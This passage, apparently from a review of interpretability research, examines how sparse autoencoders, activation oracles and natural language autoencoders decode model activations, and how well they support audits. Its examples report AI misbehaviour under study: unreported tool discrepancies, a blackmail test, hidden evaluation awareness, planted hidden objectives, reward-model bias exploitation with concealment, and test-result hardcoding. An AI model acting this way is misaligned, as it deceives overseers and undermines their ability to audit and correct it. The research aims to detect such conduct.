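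Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar control to the autoencoders themselves. They fixed some components at random values or, in one version, kept each feature's direction within about 37 degrees of a random start. The labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and editing the model through them worked just as well (0.73 against 0.72). The usual scores therefore can't confirm that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The result doesn't show that ordinary features are meaningless, because the rest of each autoencoder trained normally.

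### A target model that has learned nothing

Researchers can also randomise the target model instead of the reader. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of the features, and a judge used each label to decide which marked tokens really activated the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random input vector each time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

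A random model still passes on information about which token it received. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word "dog", and the label "dog" will be accurate although the model has learned nothing about dogs. To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spreads across different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature active on only one token has H = 0, and one spread equally over four tokens has H = log 4, or about 1.39. In trained models H rose in the later layers, while in random models it stayed low. A breakdown by layer can therefore reveal a difference that the overall score hides.

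The same control would be useful for activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. If a reader trained on a random target answered a set of questions as well as one trained on the real target, then answering those questions would not require anything the real target had learned.

### Asking the target

A reader may be accurate but unnecessary if prompting the target model directly reveals the same content. Direct prompting is a fair control only if researchers try several methods, including prewritten openings like those that revealed the coded instruction.

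| Control | What a clear win over it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The full text without the activation | That this text-only model could do as well | A stronger or better trained text-only model |
| Text recovered from the activation | That this inverter recovers enough text to do as well | A better inverter |
| Different facts in reader and target | That the reader used only its own knowledge | If the reader fails, whether the activation held the fact |
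| An activation from another input | Guessing, or an answer suggested by the question | Text inversion |
| The same text, with different weights or steering | Text inversion | Whether the reader found only a trace of training or steering |
| An untrained reader | That the underlying model could do as well without training | Whether training taught it to read or to guess better |
| A randomly initialised target | That the score needs nothing the target learned | Whether the target uses what it learned |
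| Asking the target | That the prompts tried make the reader unnecessary | Prompts that nobody tried |

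## Testing whether decoded content explains behaviour

A decoded statement can pass all of these controls without explaining anything the model did. Suppose a model has inferred that its user is Canadian, and the user asks for the boiling point of water. A decoder that outputs "the user is Canadian" describes the activation correctly, but the model would have given anyone the same answer. Researchers can test whether decoded content affects behaviour by changing that content inside the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They can also check the decoded account with a different method, or use it to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

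### True content with no effect

A model computes many things it doesn't use to produce a given output. In image models that count objects, a probe can read the count from final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found that swapping those activations no longer changes the answer. Presumably the model has already moved the information elsewhere.

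*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case in small models trained on sequences of brackets. A probe's estimates of how many brackets were still open correlated at 0.67 with the true number. Removing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder test sequences. But intervening on the vectors that determine which earlier positions a layer reads from showed that these directions help guide the models' attention. A finding that a model does not use some content therefore applies only to the kind of intervention and the measure of behaviour that were tested.

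Redundancy can also hide a feature's effect on behaviour. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) examines how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active mainly for one name. Removing one of them cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7, from an average of 3.7. But with 15 such features removed at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. The 15 features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the model could probably get the name from the rest.

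More selective features tended to have weaker causal effects (correlation −0.56). When the prompts changed, some features stayed active for the same names but had much less influence on the answer. How clearly a feature represents something is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. Tiwari and colleagues similarly found that, for truth probes, the weights alone didn't show which features the model used.

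### How much a feature contributes to the activation

An encoding probe measures something between decodability and use. An ordinary probe predicts a property from the activation, whereas an encoding probe predicts the activation from a list of known properties. Researchers then leave one property out and see how much worse the prediction gets:

contribution = E(all properties except this one) − E(all properties),

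where E is the share of the activation's variance that the probe fails to explain. If E is 0.30 with every property and 0.35 without the speaker's identity, identity contributes 0.05.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) applied the encoding probe to wav2vec2, a speech model. Speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in the last few layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations there.

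The method also separates properties that usually occur together, such as a word and its part of speech, because it measures what each adds once the other is already on the list. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it is observational and can't establish causes. A small contribution may still have a large effect on behaviour. For example, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, yet deleting its strongest contents nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning.

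### Steering with an edited description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) offers a convenient way to intervene, because its second model turns text back into an activation. The researcher takes the description z of an activation h and edits it to get z′. The reconstructor R converts both into activations, and the researcher adds their difference to the target model:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

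where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the two descriptions give (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The difference is (0, −1.6), or (0, −1) after scaling to length one. With α = 0.5, the new activation is (3, 1.5). Errors that the reconstructor makes in both versions cancel out. However, the scaling means that an edit that hardly moves the reconstruction gets as strong a push as one that moves it a lot.

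The rabbit-to-mouse experiment on Claude's rhyming couplet used this method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every part of the description related to the planned ending, including "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered Claude Opus 4.6 only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines partly broke down, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so it didn't give Claude a coherent new plan.

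A stricter test replaces the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the plan. It may have failed on Opus because the NLA reads a layer where the plan has less influence, because the plan is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

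The researchers point out a weakness in the rhyme result. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might make Claude more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan.

Their reward experiment avoids this. A line of code in the system prompt gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without that line, Claude always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions referred to the reward and suggested that Claude was considering both odd and even answers.

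The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description at the last character of the reward code. They averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions, added it only at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times. Claude gave odd numbers more often with this vector than with a random one, and every answer was still a number. The edited text contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the vector must have influenced the choice less directly than by making a word from that text more likely.

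This experiment is fragile, however. Small changes to the prompt, or even to the numerical details of the computation, alter how often Claude gives an even number, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a fairly weak control, since most directions in an activation have no particular connection with rewards. A stricter control would be an equally strong vector made by editing a different part of the same description.

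### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit shows that the direction affects the behaviour, but the original description could still be inaccurate, because the edit itself may add the content that changes the behaviour.

Reasoning models often stop to double-check work that is already right. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) found 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to question its work, and edited the NLA's description of the activation at each. The edit replaced the final paragraph, which predicted the next words, with a fixed one about continuing the derivation. Vitenko then averaged the 35 resulting activation differences into one direction and added it at paragraph breaks in other problems. This shortened the model's output on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

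The NLA was not very accurate on written reasoning. It explained 30% of the variance in those activations, compared with 63% on web pages and chats, and one of its descriptions quoted a sentence that wasn't in the solution. Vitenko acknowledges not testing whether generic text would work without the descriptions. Directions built from more points or more solutions were nearly identical, which may mean that most of the effect came from the fixed paragraph. The opposite edit, which predicted a double-check, did not make the model check more often, although subtracting the original direction did. An edited description can therefore steer a model effectively even if it doesn't reliably indicate what the vector will do.

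Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the reward experiment as evidence that the NLA captured Claude's "latent belief about the situation". Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, that the vector carries the content of the edit and so Claude may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The altered state could be a belief, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, and the vector could affect any of them in the same way.

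Further tests could help distinguish a change in what Claude takes the rule to be from greater obedience to the user. If the edit changed what Claude takes the rule to be, Claude should give a different answer when asked which numbers earn a reward, and it should avoid even numbers when the user asks for one. If the edit only made Claude more obedient, Claude would give more even numbers when the user asks for one. Swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space came closer to this kind of test, because one change altered the answers to four different questions. The reward experiment measured a single choice, so it supports the claim that Claude represents and uses the reward rule, but calling this a belief goes further than the evidence.

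The same doubt applies to evaluation awareness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, the NLA's descriptions mentioned tests more or less often, as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that reflects only how artificial a prompt looks could respond in the same way.

### Checking the account with another method

When an edit is impractical, researchers can look for independent evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. A user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied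 on that answer.

The researchers compared this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while Claude read the original problem, and one for "ends in 92" was active while it read the tool's result. Both contributed to Claude's answer, but the "ends with 91" feature contributed more. The graph doesn't depend on the NLA's text, so it is independent evidence for the precomputed answer, but it doesn't test what the descriptions suggested about deception.

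An attribution graph is still an estimate, and Šekrst and Geld describe how researchers tested one. Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included a feature for Texas. When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California, Claude answered Sacramento. The equivalent test here would be to suppress the "ends with 91" feature and see whether Claude reported 492.

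Training data can also corroborate decoded content. When Claude answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's early references to Russian led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. These examples are stronger support than another description would be, because they exist regardless of what the NLA produces.

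Researchers might have thought of these explanations without the NLA, however. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models whose training had ended before that paper was published, and asked for five possible causes each time. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and for the rigged tool it was always the first. An NLA that supports an obvious guess can still be useful, but only if its output would have been different had the guess been wrong.

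### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

If a description explains a behaviour, it should help someone predict when the behaviour will change. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test this on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. After an AI agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, Gemma made such errors in 1 of 30, so the original names were causing them.

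CHIVE finds such cases by sampling 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. An agent picks out unexpected behaviours and tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. These counts are the ground truth. An edit is labelled as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. The test excludes edits in between. The agent also writes an explanation, but the labels don't depend on whether that explanation is right.

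In the test, a language model reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. It does this with the transcript alone, or with up to five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how well three predictors ranked 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma 3 27B, measured by AUROC:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With autoencoder |
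|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and when the predictor could make more queries or read more positions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

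The predictors used the NLA's descriptions. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

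In another case, the NLA helped by showing that Gemma's wrong explanation of a code fragment came from a memorised association rather than the surrounding code. Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With the NLA, Opus became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits with no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect.

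The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for three, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions at every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

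### Why planted behaviour looks easier to explain

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find secrets in fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause of the behaviour lies. A planted secret appears in the activations but not in the prompt, so auditors can sometimes find a Taboo word just by looking at the start of the assistant's turn for a concept that the conversation never mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of an input, so it doesn't stand out.

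This account fits the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text and the poor results of activation oracles on ordinary reasoning. But the two kinds of test also differ in what they require. A tool can name a secret word by decoding its content alone, whereas CHIVE requires predicting what would happen if something were different. The causes in CHIVE are also always visible in the prompt, so a tool has less to add to what a predictor can learn by reading it. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the tools on CHIVE's kind of question about planted quirks, such as whether removing the trigger would stop the reaction. If the tools failed there too, the kind of question would matter more than whether the quirk was planted.

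CHIVE also has limits as a test of interpretability. Anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Interpretability tools are most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as when researchers want to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its decision. The predictors also couldn't steer the model, since that would come close to running the experiment. The results are therefore a reason for caution about explanations that researchers have read but not tested by steering, and they don't contradict the steering experiments.

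### Hints and unwritten reasoning

Bazzani and Mossing built a narrower test of the same ability. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model answered the last question wrong, either the square caused the error or the model would have made it anyway. To determine which, they asked the question five times with the square and five times without. They kept 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and had a judge read the NLA's description at the last square and estimate the probability that the square caused the error.

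Neither longer training nor the changes to the NLA that helped on other tests improved the scores much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's linear probe gives reason to doubt this, because it detected a hint's effect that the NLA descriptions missed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood adds that a description can mention an influence without reporting whether it changed the outcome.

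Researchers tested whether the released NLAs can reveal the steps behind an answer when the model writes none. They had models answer competition maths problems immediately and used the NLAs to describe the activation just before the answer. On the easiest 123 problems, 76% of the descriptions before Gemma 3 27B's right answers contained at least a hint of relevant reasoning, but only 16% resembled a chain of steps. Before wrong answers, 14% contained such a hint. Across the full set of about 900 problems, only 2 of 763 descriptions before wrong answers identified a mistake that plausibly explained the error.

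A description may give a correct method that the model didn't use. The NLA could recover the problem from the activation and add a standard way to solve it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten reconstructed the activations as well as the NLA's descriptions did. Bazzani and Mossing's maths test has the same limitation, because its judge credits any method that is plausible given the problem and the answer.

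One of the two identified mistakes seemed to pass a causal test. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime), and it answered 561 instead of 6. The description referred to Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When the researchers edited this confusion out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6. But vectors from edits to other problems also corrected the answer 17% of the time. Across 65 problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with the edit from a random other problem corrected 10.

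## Auditing a model whose secrets are unknown

Researchers could tell that the Carmichael-number edit proved little because they could test it on other problems with known answers. An auditor investigating a new model has no known answers to score decoded outputs against, because nobody knows what secrets the model has, if any.

When a model's secrets are unknown, the auditor usually starts from an odd behaviour, reads the descriptions of activations around it, and treats whatever recurs as a hypothesis. The auditor then works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were right, and checks that without using the tool that produced the descriptions. To measure how common a hidden state is, the auditor also needs transcripts where the state should be absent, and ways of making it more or less likely.

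A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may have no secret or the search may have missed it. Running the same search on a model with a planted secret gives a rough estimate of the chance of a miss. That estimate is probably too low, since planted secrets can be unusually easy to read.

### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this procedure when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected the user was not a native English speaker and that it had fixated on Russian as the user's real language.

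Claude's Russian reply did not seem to depend on the word "vodka", though that was the obvious explanation. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

They then searched the descriptions of five transcripts for the names of languages. Claude had switched to Russian in one transcript, and to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish in the others. References to the language of the reply appeared well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the NLA had just tended to produce the names of foreign languages, the wrong ones would have appeared too.

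This persistence led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained faulty pairs, each with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer, and they later found them. A model can predict the language of such an answer only by finding traces of that language in the English text, so training on these pairs would teach the model to search closely for signs of a user's native language.

Finding the pairs supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove that they caused the switching. That would require retraining the model without them.

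### Measuring an unspoken suspicion

A model may suspect that it is being tested without showing any visible sign. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Counting how often a model mentions this suspicion can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

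Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the suspicion in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They counted a transcript as aware if the grader accepted the NLA's description at any of 50 random tokens from Claude's responses, excluding tool calls. They used a separate grader to check whether Claude had voiced any suspicion.

The 4% noise floor came from two flagged coding sessions. Both were about designing evaluations, so the grader apparently flagged them because of their topic. The floor could therefore be higher for users who work on AI testing.

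Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced a suspicion. But 5% is a low threshold, because the floor was estimated from only 50 sessions and could be as high as 14%. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is clearly above 14%, while the 16% on destructive coding is only slightly above it. A rate of 6% on another evaluation would be weak evidence of awareness.

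Asking Claude afterwards would be much simpler, but the model could then reread the whole transcript and notice clues it missed while responding. This approach also relies on the model answering honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the NLA is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives one activation at a time, and that its explanations might be honest even if the target model's answers would not be.

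### Three substitutes for ground truth

Since nobody can observe the suspicion itself, the researchers changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the measurement followed.

One of these tests compared evaluations with real use. The real traffic included coding sessions, ordinary conversations, and conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. The flagged conversations were a harder control because they can resemble alignment tests. Measured awareness was low, though not zero, on all the real traffic.

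The researchers also steered the model with a vector built from the difference between a prompt saying the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. They added the vector at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical activation size. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness of being tested and subtracting it lowered that awareness, even on benchmarks where Claude never mentioned being tested. In an earlier set of nine alignment evaluations, six had readings near zero before steering. In the other three, stronger steering away from the idea of a test steadily lowered both measured and spoken awareness.

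Finally, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. In one, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

All three results are what we would expect if the NLA detected suspicion. But Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to each, because a state that reflected only how artificial a prompt looks could produce the same pattern. The tests therefore don't establish that, in any particular transcript, Claude believed it was being tested.

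The blackmail evaluation shows that the NLA measurement can miss suspicion that Claude voices. In this test, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which Claude could use to stop him. This evaluation provided the best check on the measurement because it was the only one where Claude voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, yet the NLA measurement was lower than the spoken rate. This is partly because 50 random tokens from a response thousands of tokens long can easily miss a short remark. But even descriptions of tokens next to the remark showed no sign of suspicion. Low readings on other evaluations are therefore weak evidence that Claude suspected nothing.

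### A model that marks its own suspicion

These tests lack a label for each prompt that records whether the model recognised it as a test. In November 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* introduced a model trained to provide this label. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, the X100 series, that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed remarks about evaluation and the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

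How often the model writes § depends strongly on what it is told about its situation. When the system prompt identified it as an X100 model, it wrote § on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The rate fell to 0.1% when the prompt added that this was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation.

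The symbol is still an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output had included a remark that the question looked like a test item (correlation 0.42), but not on those where the output had included doubts about the purpose of a request (−0.09). On tasks where the model acts through tools, the symbol appeared less than 7% of the time, even when the prompt stated that it was an evaluation. A missing symbol therefore doesn't always mean that the model didn't recognise the test.

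The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built every reader on the original model, so none could have learned what § meant. The table shows the AUC of the best reader of each kind, where 0.5 is chance, using activations from just before the reasoning began:

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
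| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these modest scores overstate how well the readers work, because the researchers chose the best of 10 probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts by their performance on the label itself. With the same choice of 18 readouts, an untrained copy of the model reached a median of 0.58, so training the oracle added little. On BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, so a reader could do well there by detecting the format.

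The experiment used only one trained model and didn't include an NLA. But an auditor who relied on any of these readers to decide whether this model had recognised a given test would often be wrong.

### Where to read, and how much

The blackmail case raises the question of how many tokens an auditor should read. If a signal appears at a share p of positions, the chance that m random positions all miss it is

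(1 − p)ᵐ.

To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs about 150 positions if the signal appears at 2% of them, 300 at 1%, and 3,000 at 0.1%. At about 500 tokens per description, 3,000 positions would take 1.5 million tokens for one transcript.

Choosing positions well takes much less computation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four sets of transcripts, using the NLAs released for open models, whose descriptions average about 130 tokens. Two of the sets contained attacks that try to replace a model's instructions, and the other two contained lies and Taboo words. A judge decided whether each description was about the relevant threat.

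On three of the four sets, only 1% to 30% of descriptions were useful, and these were concentrated in predictable places. In one set of attacks, descriptions of tokens inside the injected instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about the threat as descriptions of tokens elsewhere.

The researchers compared 13 signals from the target model's computation, such as how surprising each token was and how much the activation had just changed. They also trained a simple ranker on the layout of the chat, using only each token's position, who was speaking and whether the token belonged to the template around the messages. The ranker beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and data. On three of the four datasets, reading 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of reading them all.

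However, the ranker learned from descriptions that a judge had already labelled, and each set had its threat in a fixed part of the conversation. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't train it this way. It would be safer to describe every position in a few transcripts, see where unusual content tends to appear, and keep some random positions in the sample in case the next secret is somewhere else.

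An auditor can also cover a long transcript with descriptions of averaged activations, as Bazzani and Mossing did. They scale each activation to length one and compute

average = (1/w) · Σ h/‖h‖,

where w is the number of positions. With w = 256, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs only 40 descriptions.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose a signal has strength 1 at k neighbouring positions, and every position also has unrelated content of strength 1 that varies independently. Averaging reduces the unrelated content to 1/√w and the signal to min(k, w)/w, so the signal's strength relative to the rest is min(k, w)/√w:

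| Positions averaged | Signal at 1 position | Signal at 64 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 4 |

This fits Bazzani and Mossing's results. The Taboo word, which was concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, became harder to recover each time the window widened. Signs of a made-up value became easier to find as the window widened, but only until it was longer than the made-up passage. Training the NLA partly on averages of 4 to 256 activations made it better at detecting the Taboo word and injected concepts in wide windows. Its performance on single activations stayed about the same on most tests.

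Wide windows therefore suit a first pass over a long transcript, but they will miss content that the model represents only briefly. The start of each assistant turn is worth reading separately.

### Handing the audit to an agent

People can't read thousands of descriptions for every new model, so researchers have begun to give the tools to AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such an agent on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain it.

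The auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It then wrote a report on the target's odd behaviours and their root cause. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target knew its behaviours exploited documented biases of reward models, not just notice the chocolate. It could do this, for instance, by naming the Oxford study or finding activations in which the target labelled its own behaviour that way.

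According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show a bias, read the NLA's descriptions of the response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model that was trained on them.

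The NLA also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data. It made no difference when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, who tended to assume the problem lay in later training and searched there.

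The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The researchers had trained it on general text that didn't include the invented study. In an earlier experiment, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own data, so that autoencoder may have mainly helped them search the data.

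Several details make the NLA's result a less impressive guide to real audits. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth for Claude, their output mentioned individual biases but never the reward-model idea. An auditor with no prior knowledge would probably have started with the usual layer and missed the root cause. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

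With a win rate of 12% to 15%, most reports were wrong or incomplete. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, ten audits would produce at least one correct report about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to work out which reports were correct.

### Which tools help an agent

One model is a narrow basis for choosing auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted every behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and documents describing it. To teach the models not to confess, they either had them imitate answers with the confession removed or used a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

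An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. These are some of the overall results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
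| Prewritten openings, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used no activations. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the target's answers to the agent. The same techniques did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts, partly because it seldom used them. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent was given a text-completion tool, it never used the tool.

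Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had learned by imitation to hide it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering worked best, each outperforming plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

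One exception was a model that argued against regulating AI. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two prompting tools that used generated prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the "tool-to-agent gap". For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. A tool that reads activations can therefore do well when a judge scores its output directly and still make an audit worse.

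AuditBench didn't test NLAs, so it can't show whether they would beat the prompting tools. It does give a reason to discount the earlier success of NLAs. The Haiku model had learned about its biases from documents, and document-trained models were the easiest to audit in AuditBench. Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, and a stronger agent might use noisy evidence better. For now, an auditor should try varied prompting before reading activations.

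### Use in audits and monitoring

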